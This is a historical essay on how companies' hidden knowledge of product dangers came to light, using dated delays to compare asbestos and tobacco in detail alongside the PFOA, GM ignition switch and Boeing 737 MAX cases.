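# How concealed industrial dangers became public, and how long it took

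## What counts as a concealed danger, and how to date its exposure

A *danger sign* is a test result, report, complaint or analysis inside a company that indicates its product may seriously harm people. *Concealment* means keeping a danger sign from regulators, users or the public. A company can do this by lying or withholding data, or unintentionally, by leaving the evidence scattered among its departments.

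People mostly study such cases to find out whether someone could have acted sooner. The EU's European Environment Agency has published two large collections on that question. *Late lessons from early warnings* covers 1896 to 2000, and its 2013 sequel of the same name examines cases including leaded petrol, tobacco and fossil fuels for lessons about newer products. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, summarized the sequel's central question as whether earlier action could have prevented harm from tobacco, asbestos and lead. The same question now arises about the companies that build AI.

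Seven cases are documented well enough to follow closely. Makers of asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre, wrote to one another about lung disease among workers, and their letters surfaced decades later in an injury lawsuit. Cigarette companies publicly disputed what their own scientists had found, until a leaked box of papers and then a state lawsuit brought out millions of pages. The chemical company DuPont used a compound called PFOA to make Teflon, and a farmer's lawsuit over dead cattle opened the company's files. General Motors (GM) sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position and disable the airbags, a defect that came to light after an outside expert compared two versions of the part. The makers of leaded gasoline paid for much of the research on its safety, and independent scientists eventually made their own measurements. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner carried flight-control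 software that one group of regulators knew too little about, and two crashes killed 346 people. Scientists at the oil company Exxon studied how carbon dioxide warms the climate, and reporters later traced that work through archives and former employees.

### Four situations that go by one name

"Cover-up" is the usual word for all of this, and it lumps together things that work quite differently.

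In the plainest case, someone who owes a regulator a truthful account gives a false or partial one. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing accepted a charge that two of its pilots had deceived one group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about the flight-control software. Prosecutors also acknowledged there that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the software's expanded role. So part of the agency had the information, but the group that decided on pilot training did not.

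A company can withhold a test result without making a false statement. Whether this is illegal depends on whether the company has a duty to report the result. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical manufacturer to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA (2013) alleged that DuPont had obtained data in 1981 showing PFOA passing from pregnant workers to their babies, and had not reported it. DuPont argued that the data merely confirmed animal results it had already submitted. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that the company settled without admitting guilt or liability.

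Knowledge is harder to recognise when it is scattered across departments and nobody has put it together. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to explain why it had taken so long to recall its cars. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, he described employees working in "silos" who did not share information. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* recounts that committees studied the switch for 11 years without connecting it to the airbag failures. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a few engineers in other departments had received emails describing a change to the part but apparently never took the information in. Individual employees had the facts in their inboxes, but the people who needed to combine them had not done so.

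Another kind of hazard is debated openly while the industry pays for much of the research and steers it. *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program* distinguishes between research that cigarette companies did explicitly intending that it not be published and research they published to confuse the picture. The second practice hardly fits the idea of secrecy, since the papers are in print, but readers don't know the purpose behind them.

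One case can pass through several of these situations. Knowledge of the defect was scattered across GM for years, but prosecutors charged the company with actively concealing it from spring 2012 to February 2014, after staff had connected the facts. The situations also call for different remedies. A power to demand test results helps when a firm is withholding a study, but does little when the relevant information is incomplete and spread across several offices. The obvious remedy for steered research is research that someone else funds.

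### Three dates and two delays

To compare cases as unlike as these, it helps to fix three dates.

- The *knowledge date* is the earliest date at which documents show that someone responsible inside the company had the danger sign.
- The *danger date* is when outsiders had good public evidence that the product was dangerous, whatever the company knew.
- The *proof date* is when the public could see evidence that the company had known.

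Two delays follow by subtraction:

warning delay = danger date − knowledge date

proof delay = proof date − knowledge date

A hypothetical firm starts selling a floor sealant in 1950. In 1970 its laboratory reports that the vapour damages rats' livers, and the research director initials the report. In 1982 a university team publishes a study of floor-layers with liver disease. In 1995 a lawsuit makes the 1970 report public. Counting from 1970, the warning delay is 12 years and the proof delay is 25 years.

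Suppose instead that a factory inspector had published a convincing study of sick floor-layers in 1966, before the firm tested anything. The warning delay would then be 1966 − 1970, or minus 4 years, because outsiders knew first. If nobody outside the firm had ever looked, the papers from the lawsuit would be the first public evidence of both the danger and the firm's knowledge of it.

| Version | Knowledge date | Danger date | Proof date | Warning delay | Proof delay |
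|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University study comes first | 1970 | 1982 | 1995 | 12 years | 25 years |
| Inspector is ahead of the firm | 1970 | 1966 | 1995 | −4 years | 25 years |
| Lawsuit brings out everything | 1970 | 1995 | 1995 | 25 years | 25 years |

The proof delay is 25 years in every row. Yet a floor-layer in the second row could have read a warning 29 years earlier than one in the third. Anyone who wants to know how soon people could have protected themselves should therefore look mainly at the warning delay. (Mainly, because proof of what a company knew can also settle an argument about the danger itself, especially where the industry has spent years muddying the science.)

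A court must decide whether somebody knew and stayed silent, so it can do little until it has evidence of that, and by then old claims may have lapsed. In the DuPont case, EPA counted the days from 15 June 1981, when DuPont had the data on pregnant workers, to 6 March 2001, when the agency received them in a lawyer's letter. It calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of about $183.8 million for that one violation. If DuPont had persuaded a judge to count only the last five years before the complaint, the maximum would have fallen to about $16.6 million.

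Dates in a table look more exact than they are. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* gives two possible dates for when GM knew of the danger in its ignition switch. Engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch moved too easily, and by spring 2012 staff knew that this could keep airbags from deploying. GM told its regulator and the public of the link in February 2014. A fair account gives both delays, about twelve years from the earlier date and some 20 months from the later one. The 2002 finding counts as a danger sign only if a loose switch already pointed to serious harm, and GM's engineers later decided that it posed no safety concern.

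Setting the danger date also takes judgement. Routledge's *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century* (2013) opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who wrote in 1898 of the "evil effects of asbestos dust". This was a very early outside warning, but one inspector's observation may not amount to good public evidence. A historian who requires stronger evidence will get a later danger date and a longer warning delay. A document that a regulator receives but keeps in its own files does not fix the date.

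### Latency

*Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible injury. In this example, the invented sealant has a latency of 15 years, and sales stop as soon as the danger becomes public. In the first version, sales stop in 1982 and the last people exposed fall ill in 1997. If the firm had published its rat study in 1970, the last illnesses would have come in 1985. The people exposed because of the twelve-year delay therefore fall ill between 1985 and 1997, and a count of the sick in 1982 would have included none of them.

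Asbestos is the largest real case of this. *The Precautionary Principle*, Laurie Kazan-Allen's review for an anti-asbestos campaign group of the European agency's first volume, cites a projection that asbestos-related disease would kill 500,000 people in six West European countries by 2029.

Long latency also slows outsiders, who have few patients to count in the early years. A mechanical fault has almost no latency. Airlines began flying the 737 MAX in 2017, and the crashes followed in October 2018 and March 2019, so investigators could start with the wreckage.

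### How the law opens files, and closes them

Much of the evidence in these cases came out through lawsuits, above all in the United States, where each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This stage of a lawsuit is called *discovery*. The federal rule, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense", provided that the request is proportionate to the case.

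But discovery gives the papers to the opposing lawyers, not to the public. A *protective order* is a court order that keeps such material from outsiders. According to EDRM's *Rule 26*, either party, or anyone else who must produce documents, may ask for one. A *confidential settlement* can have a similar effect. The company pays, the injured person drops the suit, and both promise to keep quiet about some or all of the case. If the sealant firm's opponents had read the rat study in 1990 under a protective order, the proof date would still be 1995.

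*Privilege* shields confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) carries a privilege notice on its cover. A client can waive the protection, and GM did so for certain documents when it cooperated with prosecutors. Boeing's agreement let the company keep withholding privileged material if it listed what it withheld and could show that each claim was valid. In principle, privilege covers the communication and not the underlying facts, so sending a rat study to a lawyer does not make the study itself privileged.

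A *subpoena* is a legal demand for documents or testimony, with penalties for refusing. Courts, congressional committees and many agencies can issue subpoenas, so a company can receive one even if nobody has sued it.

In a *deferred prosecution agreement*, prosecutors file a criminal charge against a company but agree to put it on hold. The company typically admits a written statement of facts, pays money, and promises to change its conduct. If it keeps to the terms, usually for a few years (three for both GM and Boeing), the prosecutors ask the court to drop the charge. These agreements are useful to historians because they make the admitted facts public without a trial, although the two sides negotiated the wording and no jury tested it.

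Such a bargain can also fail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that prosecutors declared Boeing in breach in May 2024, that a judge rejected the guilty plea the two sides then arranged, and that he dismissed the charge in November 2025 after they made a new deal without a plea. An appeals court refused to revive the case (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026) and declined in May 2026 to rehear it (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

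### How far a case history can go

A good case history establishes who had which document, on what day, and what they did next. This sequence can often show how a warning was not passed on. Valukas's team had over 41 million documents and more than 350 interviews to work with, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. A single well-documented case is also enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that no large manufacturer would leave a fatal defect unrepaired for years.

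These cases cannot show how often companies conceal dangers. That would require a count of all the companies that had signs of danger, including those that promptly reported them, and no such list exists. The European agency chose its cases for what they could teach, and partly with a transatlantic audience in mind. Companies that reported dangers at once tend to make less interesting case studies, and successful concealments are missing because they never became public (survivorship bias).

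The surviving papers are lopsided in other ways. *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China*, a study of British American Tobacco's lobbying there, draws on few documents from the company's Chinese subsidiary, because the plaintiffs whose lawsuits opened the archive had not sued that subsidiary. When a company commissions the history, readers may reasonably wonder what its investigator left out. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused Valukas in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) of omitting evidence that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect, and of building "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges".

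Hindsight can make a warning seem clearer than it was at the time. A historian who already knows about the deaths will pick the one alarming memo out of millions of pages, and its importance will seem obvious. The engineer who received it had many other messages to read that day and did not know which would matter ten years later. A knowledge date therefore marks when a danger sign reached someone responsible, which may be well before anyone in the company understood it.

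## Asbestos: company letters produced in an injury lawsuit

Sumner Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, one of the biggest American asbestos companies, from 1929 to 1953. About 6,000 documents from the personal files he kept in the company vault, mainly letters to and from others in the industry, became known as the Sumner Simpson papers. Later argument mostly concerned a handful of the letters, especially three from the autumn of 1935. Mansmann (1991) quoted all three in *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc.*, when a federal appeals court had to decide whether a jury should see them.

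On 25 September an editor at the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson whether he would object to an article about his firm's dust controls. She reminded him that the magazine had published nothing on asbestosis, the lung scarring caused by asbestos dust, because he had always asked it not to. Simpson forwarded her letter to Vandiver Brown, the in-house lawyer at Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos manufacturer, and wrote, "I think the less said about asbestosis, the better off we are." (Press accounts usually print "asbestos" there, which obscures that Simpson meant the disease.) Brown agreed two days later, but added that if the magazine did print something, it should use American data, because a Dr. Lanza had often told him that American cases were milder than English ones.

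Anthony Lanza, a doctor, worked for Metropolitan Life, which insured much of the industry against workers' claims. According to Richards (1978), in *New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers*, a Washington Post report on the papers, Lanza had studied asbestos and lung damage for the companies. In 1934 he let Brown and another industry lawyer read his text before publication, and they asked him to soften it. Brown assured him that nobody wanted him to change a scientific fact, but Lanza lowered his estimate of the harm. Brown cited Lanza as an authority in 1935, a year after helping to tone down his account.

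### From the vault to Congress

Simpson's son William, who also became president of the company, testified about where the papers had been. Until 1969 they were in the vault, which only the two Simpsons, two secretaries and the guards could enter. William then kept the box in a closet at his office. In 1974 it went to John Marsh, the company's director of environmental affairs, who at some point told him that the papers had to do with asbestos disease. In 1977 the company gave them to its lawyers because the other side in a pending lawsuit had asked for documents.

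Accounts date the discovery to either 1977 or 1978, depending on which of two events they mean. In 1977 the papers left the company's offices for a lawsuit. In 1978 Ronald Motley, a South Carolina lawyer for sick workers, learned about them and spread them. Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* recounts that Motley came across a list of exhibits from an injured worker's case while he was in Newark, New Jersey, with Henry Weinstein, a Los Angeles Times reporter. The worker's lawyer had filed the list publicly because the federal rules of the time required it. Motley then filed a motion that compelled Raybestos to hand over the papers.

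No protective order bound him, so he gave copies to other lawyers and to Weinstein. That October, a House subcommittee received many of the documents while it was considering how to compensate asbestos victims. The industry wanted a law that would make the government pay some of the claims. John Lawrence, a former congressional aide, told Reuters that the papers undercut that effort, and the bill never advanced. Since 2000, federal rules have barred lawyers from routinely filing such discovery material, so a visitor to the Newark courthouse today would probably find no such log.

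A court first weighed the papers in one of Motley's own cases. In April 1978 a South Carolina jury had rejected a claim against ten asbestos firms by the family of a dead insulation worker. Motley took the papers to the judge, James Price, who ordered a new trial in August because they would probably have changed the verdict. Price saw in them "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s" to play down the danger for fear of lawsuits. He also gave weight to records that firms had received compensation claims before 1964 from people who merely used asbestos products. He called these "compelling proof" that the makers knew the danger reached beyond their factories. The companies appealed. Johns-Manville's lawyer denied that the papers showed any suppression and said that many of the old claims lacked a complete medical file. Price had decided only that a jury ought to hear the evidence,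 and by November none had.

### What doctors had already published

Published reports had already described asbestosis by 1935. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* traces the published record back to 1918, when a radiology journal described changes in the X-rays of 15 people who had worked around asbestos. A Massachusetts foreman filed the first official American compensation claim in 1927, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial on the disease in January 1928. In 1930 British government inspectors reported widespread lung scarring among asbestos textile workers, and dust regulations followed. Simpson was worried about articles already published in British trade magazines.

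His company had its own evidence by then. An exhibit filed with Newport News Shipbuilding's *Interrogatories and Requests for Production of Documents* in a 1983 lawsuit lists twenty early compensation claims against Raybestos, nearly all for asbestosis. The first claim dates from 1933, and fourteen date from 1939. If 1933 is the knowledge date and the British report of 1930 is the danger date, the warning delay for asbestosis among factory workers is minus three years. The proof delay, from 1933 to 1978, is 45 years.

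The outside evidence on lung cancer came later. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a 1975 lecture, describes how slowly it built up. In 1935 two American doctors reported a single lung cancer in a man with severe asbestosis, but few people took notice. In 1949 a British inspector found lung cancer in 13.2 per cent of post-mortems on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3 per cent for silicosis, a similar dust disease. The epidemiologist Richard Doll settled the question in 1955 by showing that heavily exposed factory workers had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

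Insulation workers, who cut and fitted asbestos products on building sites and in shipyards, had to wait even longer. Manufacturers could say that the factory studies did not apply to these workers. In 1964 Irving Selikoff of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and his colleagues published a study of 632 insulation workers, drawn from union records. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected at normal death rates. Selikoff also led a conference on asbestos at the New York Academy of Sciences that year. According to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, the conference changed the course of the debate.

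The big manufacturers said they first learned of the danger from this research. Kenneth Smith, a former medical director of Johns-Manville, contradicted them in sworn testimony in 1976. He said he had told company officials in 1952 that insulation workers were at risk, and that the medical staff had proposed a caution label at about that time. Johns-Manville began labelling its products in 1964, so by Smith's account the warning to insulation workers was delayed by twelve years. The 1952 date is less reliable than one taken from a letter, because Smith was recalling conversations from 24 years before and admitted having published papers that contradicted what he told the company in private.

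Workers who breathed asbestos dust had seldom read about its dangers, even after they were published. In a 1949 study of Johns-Manville workers, Smith recommended not telling men with early asbestosis about their disease while they could still work, so that they could "live and work in peace" and the company could keep using their experience. Another Johns-Manville official testified that until 1971 the firm did not tell employees when company medical examinations showed they had asbestosis or cancer. The dates of medical journal articles are therefore too early to show when workers learned of the danger. A spinner with scarred lungs might still not have heard of asbestosis in 1970, forty years after a doctor could have looked it up.

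### Winning without the letters

Claimants did not need Simpson's files to hold a manufacturer liable. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker whom the manufacturers had not adequately warned. Wisdom (1990), in *King v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc*, restated the rule from that case that the law holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and presumes that it has kept up with the science. A claimant could therefore rely on what doctors had published, whether or not the company's executives had read it.

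Richards counted more than 1,000 lawsuits in November 1978, up from a handful five years earlier, and nearly all of that growth must have come before many lawyers had seen the papers. Reuters therefore gives the papers too much credit for setting off congressional hearings, new safety rules, more victories for workers and scores of bankruptcies. The papers did help with a problem that Borel had not solved in practice. Motley had been losing because jurors believed that the companies had only recently learned of the danger, and he could now use an executive's own words to show that they had known for longer.

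### The Saranac Laboratory

In November 1936 Simpson proposed that six asbestos firms pay for research at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York. He wrote that the sponsors could decide afterwards whether to publish anything, and he favoured telling doctors the results if they were "of the right type and would not injure our companies." The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, agreed not to publish without the companies' permission. Harriet Hardy, a physician who visited him shortly before he died in 1946, recalled that he was distressed because Johns-Manville would not let him publish what he had found in the scarred lungs of cats.

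Gardner also found lung tumours in most of a small group of mice that had breathed long asbestos fibres, and he told Johns-Manville about them in 1943. He did not think this proved anything, since he had no proper comparison group and the strain of mice may have been prone to tumours. He looked for money to repeat the experiment. After his death the sponsors insisted that the laboratory leave the tumours out of its report, which appeared in 1951. Lawsuits eventually made the correspondence public, and medical journals published accounts of it in the 1990s, including one in 1995 by Gerrit Schepers, a later director of the laboratory.

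In 1943 the public evidence on whether asbestos causes cancer in people consisted largely of scattered case reports. Results from a few mice would not have settled the question, but a warning from a leading dust laboratory would have given other researchers a reason to investigate it twelve years before Doll's study. Secrecy about cancer probably did the most harm, because no outsider had yet done equivalent work. The companies also kept quiet about asbestosis, but medical journals had already described that disease.

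### What the companies said in their defence

Manufacturers argued that employers, unions and government agencies could read about the hazard in the medical literature as easily as the companies could. They also pointed to the exposure limit of the time, five million dust particles per cubic foot of air, which the US Public Health Service had suggested in 1938 and industrial hygienists adopted in the following decade. A survey of naval shipyards published in 1946 found insulation work reasonably safe. The government was also a large customer. In *Fibreboard Corp. v. Pool* (Grant, 1991), a Texas case, the companies complained that the trial judge had kept out military specifications that required asbestos in insulation.

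A manager who read the 1946 survey could honestly have believed that insulation workers faced little risk. But the dust limit came from a survey of textile workers, few of whom had been in the mills long enough for slow disease to appear, and it was meant to prevent asbestosis, not cancer. It could protect workers on a building site only if someone measured the dust there. The Borel court held that a manufacturer must also test its own products, and the evidence suggested that the makers had never tested how theirs affected insulation workers.

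The argument from open literature also fits badly with the manufacturers' claim to have learned of the danger in 1964, because if any competent reader could have known by the 1940s, so could they. Grant recorded evidence that the dangers were well known by the late 1940s, and that neither the workers in the case nor the plant's purchasing agent had ever seen the caution labels that some firms said they later put on their boxes.

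### The letters in front of juries

*Borel* had already made compensation possible without the company papers, so they mattered most for *punitive damages*, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In an early attempt to stop such claims, Raybestos asked a New Jersey federal court in *Gold v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (Ackerman, 1982) to dismiss the punitive claims or try them separately. The court let the papers in for the time being and left their relevance to be decided at trial. In *Goncalves v. Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted that judges disagreed on whether New Jersey allowed punitive damages in product cases.

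In a 1986 Pennsylvania case, the judge accepted that three of the letters were genuine but kept them from the jury. The claimant was a sheet metal worker who had handled finished products, while the letters concerned factory workers and raw asbestos. The correspondence was also incomplete. Simpson had written that it would be best to say nothing "until our survey is complete", and the judge thought Simpson might have meant only that the industry should not discuss British findings before it had American ones. That reading is possible if Simpson's letter is taken alone, but it is harder to accept alongside Brown's reply, in which he welcomed "the minimum of publicity" as being in the companies' interests.

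Other judges doubted that the papers were authentic. Mansmann rejected those doubts in March 1991, in a case brought by the family of Walter Threadgill, who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining that asbestos causes. Mansmann reasoned that nobody had offered any sign of forgery or tampering, that the vault was a likely place for a president's letters, and that the jury should weigh the gaps in the file. The Threadgills had lost at trial without the papers, perhaps because the jury thought that Johns-Manville did not know of the risk to shipyard workers in the early 1940s. The appeals court ordered a new trial, as Price had done thirteen years before.

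Claimants also used the letters against companies that had no part in them. Celotex, which had bought the insulation maker Philip Carey, objected that nobody at either firm had written or received one. Wisdom allowed the letters because they helped show what any asbestos maker could have discovered, but with an instruction to the jury limiting their use. He also upheld $1.55 million in punitive damages. Other evidence concerned Carey itself. A medical consultant had told the company in 1963 that the industry had chosen to ignore the link with cancer, and Carey ended his contract after he recommended warning labels. Celotex also argued that thousands of juries were punishing it for the same conduct. The court replied that each Texas jury set its award in proportion to the harm done to the plaintiffs in its own case.

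That complaint had more success elsewhere. In *Punitive Damages in Asbestos Personal Injury Litigation*, Behrens and Silverman (2017) describe how Judge Charles Weiner, who managed the federal asbestos cases, began in 1991 to send compensation claims to trial while holding back demands for punitive damages. Behrens and Silverman, who write as defence lawyers, present this as a way to save money for sick people who might otherwise have to claim against a bankrupt company. It also made the company papers much less useful to plaintiffs in federal court, in the same year that the Threadgill ruling cleared the way for juries to read them.

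### Turner and Newall

Britain had known about asbestosis as early as any country, but the files of its largest asbestos company, Turner and Newall, stayed closed for almost two decades after Simpson's came out. Injured British workers usually settled for modest sums, and few had the means to go through a whole company archive. Chase Manhattan, a bank that did have the means, sued Turner and Newall over the cost of dealing with asbestos fireproofing in its New York headquarters. American discovery rules let the bank's lawyers copy huge numbers of the company's records.

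The case came to trial in 1995, and the bank lost. By then, other people had obtained its lawyers' copies of the company's documents. June Hancock, who had grown up near a Turner and Newall factory in Leeds and had developed mesothelioma, used some of them to win damages that same year. The historian Geoffrey Tweedale worked through the archive and concluded that the company had broken the dust regulations of the 1930s in its own factories and had fought to keep compensation low. Peter Bartrip, another historian who used the company's records, judged its conduct reasonable by the standards of the time. Both had access to the company's files, but they still disagree, largely about what a manufacturer in 1950 should have done with what it knew.

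## Tobacco: a leaked box and a state lawsuit for millions of pages

Richard Doll, whose 1955 study settled the link between asbestos and lung cancer, had already helped link lung cancer to cigarettes. In 1950 he and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, reported that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966. The public could read about the danger about thirty years before it could read much of what the manufacturers privately believed.

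According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018), the Surgeon General's advisers classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction in 1964, after a pharmacologist on the committee persuaded them to use definitions that led to that result. The pharmacologist had undisclosed ties to the industry. No Surgeon General called nicotine addictive until 1988.

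### What the companies wrote in private

In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research on tobacco and cancer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) quote his survey and dozens of other internal papers in *Decades of Deceit*. All three represented Minnesota in its case against the industry, so they selected the papers as advocates, but they give file numbers that let readers check them.

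In January 1954, however, the manufacturers placed a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

Four years later three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the American industry to find out how many people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met believed it except one person, who did not work for a tobacco company. Ciresi and colleagues take this as proof that most American companies secretly agreed. The report is strong evidence of what the people they met believed, but rather weaker evidence for the directors who decided what to tell the public.

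In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at BAT's American subsidiary Brown & Williamson, wrote the best-known paper on nicotine, which includes the line "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". By 1975 he was running the Council for Tobacco Research, which grew out of the 1954 promise, and he called it the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy".

Cancer and addiction therefore have quite different delays.

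| Danger sign | Knowledge date | Danger date | Proof date | Warning delay | Proof delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 1953 | 1950 or 1964 | 1994 | −3 or 11 years | 41 years |
| Nicotine addiction | 1963 | 1988 | 1994 | 25 years | 31 years |

The proof date here is the year leaked company papers reached the newspapers. A historian might choose 1988, when a court case made a first batch of papers public, or 1998 for R.J. Reynolds, whose files became public mostly through the Minnesota case. The danger date for addiction is also debatable, because scientists were gradually coming to see tobacco as addictive through the 1970s and early 1980s.

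Even so, secrecy about addiction probably delayed warnings to smokers more than secrecy about cancer did. Doctors outside the industry found the link with cancer themselves, but BAT's research on nicotine was years ahead of theirs. A teenager who took up smoking in 1970 could read on the packet that it was dangerous, but the government still officially considered smoking only a habit.

### The first papers, from the 1980s

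Smokers began suing in 1954, and for forty years the companies paid them nothing. At first the companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer. In 1960, seven years after Teague's survey, a jury accepted this argument in a case against R.J. Reynolds, and the appeals court added that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable".

After the Surgeon General's report, cigarette companies argued that everybody knew the risk and smokers had freely chosen to take it. Published science had helped asbestos workers in court, because judges expected manufacturers to know it as well as an expert would, but cigarette companies could use it to argue that their customers had known the risk too. Evidence of addiction was unusually valuable in court because it undermined the claim of free choice. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying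 arm, passed on a law firm's reminder that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

A judge first compelled the tobacco companies to hand over thousands of confidential pages in *Cipollone v. Liggett*, a New Jersey case. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, puts the total from this and other injury suits of the 1980s at about 1.7 million pages. In a companion case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin privately read some of the papers the companies were withholding as privileged. He found signs of fraud, which mattered because under the *crime-fraud exception* a client loses privilege for communications in which it uses a lawyer to further a crime or fraud. Sarokin also wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". In 1992 an appeals court set aside his ruling on procedural grounds and removed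 him from the case, partly because of that remark.

The claimants' lawyers asked to withdraw the next year, after a decade of work. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds had written in a 1988 memo that the companies won by making the other side spend all its money, not by spending all of R.J. Reynolds's. Few people expected much more to emerge. Robert Rabin, a legal scholar, wrote in 1992 that new lawsuits might unearth egregious evidence of a cover-up, but that it seemed unlikely.

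Some papers became public without a lawsuit or a leak. John Hill, whose public relations firm had planned the industry's campaign of doubt, gave his files to a Wisconsin archive soon after the 1964 report, and they stayed sealed until 1989. In *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, Cummings and Pollay suspect that Hill had qualms and wanted the files to be found.

### The box from "Mr Butts"

In 1988 a law firm working for Brown & Williamson hired Merrell Williams, a paralegal, to help review millions of pages of company records and pick out those that could hurt the company in court. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages, and kept the copies when the firm laid him off in 1992. They were a small fraction of the records, but they came from material the company's lawyers were already sorting by how much it could damage the company.

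Williams had mixed motives. After doctors diagnosed him with serious heart disease, he told the firm about the copies and offered to return them. He also blamed his illness on the stress of reading them and threatened to sue unless the firm settled, but the firm sued him for theft.

By spring 1994 copies had reached Congress and several newspapers. On 12 May a box of them arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The sender used the name of Mr Butts, a cartoon character who talks children into smoking. A month earlier, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe cigarettes were addictive.

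In *Stubbing out the truth*, Glantz (1996) recalls that he showed the papers to anyone who wanted to see them but asked not to be named, because he wanted time to study them before Brown & Williamson sued. Reporters called him "a professor". The company guessed that this meant Richard Daynard, a law professor in Boston, and subpoenaed him for the papers. Daynard fought the subpoena for several months to give Glantz more time.

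Glantz moved the box to the university library mainly because visitors were crowding his tiny office. The librarians then decided to scan the papers because their reading room had a waiting list. These decisions changed the legal position, according to *the cigarette papers* (Weiner, 1996). In January 1995 a lawyer for a Mississippi barber with lung cancer told a court that the papers were public because anyone could read them in the library. Brown & Williamson, now knowing where the papers were, sent investigators to watch the reading room, demanded the papers and a list of everyone who had seen them, and sued when the university refused.

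The company said the papers were stolen property. The university replied that Brown & Williamson still had its originals and was really asking a court to prevent publication, which American judges very rarely do. The university won, and on 29 June 1995 California's Supreme Court refused to intervene. The library began putting the papers online within a day. A company spokesman complained that the decision invited anyone to steal documents and "launder them" through a library. Weiner, who was firmly on Glantz's side, found this hard to dispute.

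The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) devoted most of its issue of 19 July 1995 to five papers by Glantz and his colleagues. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) lists their sources as an anonymous sender, Congress and the private papers of a former BAT officer. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covers what employees of BAT and Brown & Williamson wrote about nicotine from 1962 to 1984. *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), a critical article in the British medical journal *The Lancet*, pointed out that the national press had reported most of the findings a year before.

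That was fair about the headlines, but the New York Times reporter who broke much of the story had seen only about a tenth of what Glantz received, and a newspaper could not easily follow one subject through 22 years of memos. The *JAMA* papers also had official backing when more than two dozen publishers had turned down Glantz's book, many for fear of a lawsuit. Journalists credited the papers with helping to persuade President Clinton to let the Food and Drug Administration try to regulate cigarettes, an attempt that eventually failed.

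Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 to 1993, could answer questions and describe a later period than the leaked papers, which stopped in the mid-1980s. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's executives regarded cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine". *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997) recounts that CBS held the interview back in November 1995 because it feared a lawsuit, and broadcast parts of it two months later. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, so the network risked a claim that it had induced him to break it.

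### Minnesota asks for the indexes

In August 1994, Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could rely less on the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the state had made no such choice. They offered to hand over only the documents they had already produced in earlier cases. Many plaintiffs' lawyers thought that would be enough, but Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and now had to produce more than four million. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and BAT in England went from none to several million. The total was about 35 million pages.

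Minnesota demanded the companies' own indexes so that it could find what it needed among the millions of pages. Lawyers for the industry began cataloguing its papers on smoking and health after *Cipollone*, and R.J. Reynolds put the cost of its catalogue at $90 million. The companies first denied having any index that matched the court's order. Then they argued that their lawyers had prepared the indexes for a lawsuit, and that the other side normally may not see such work.

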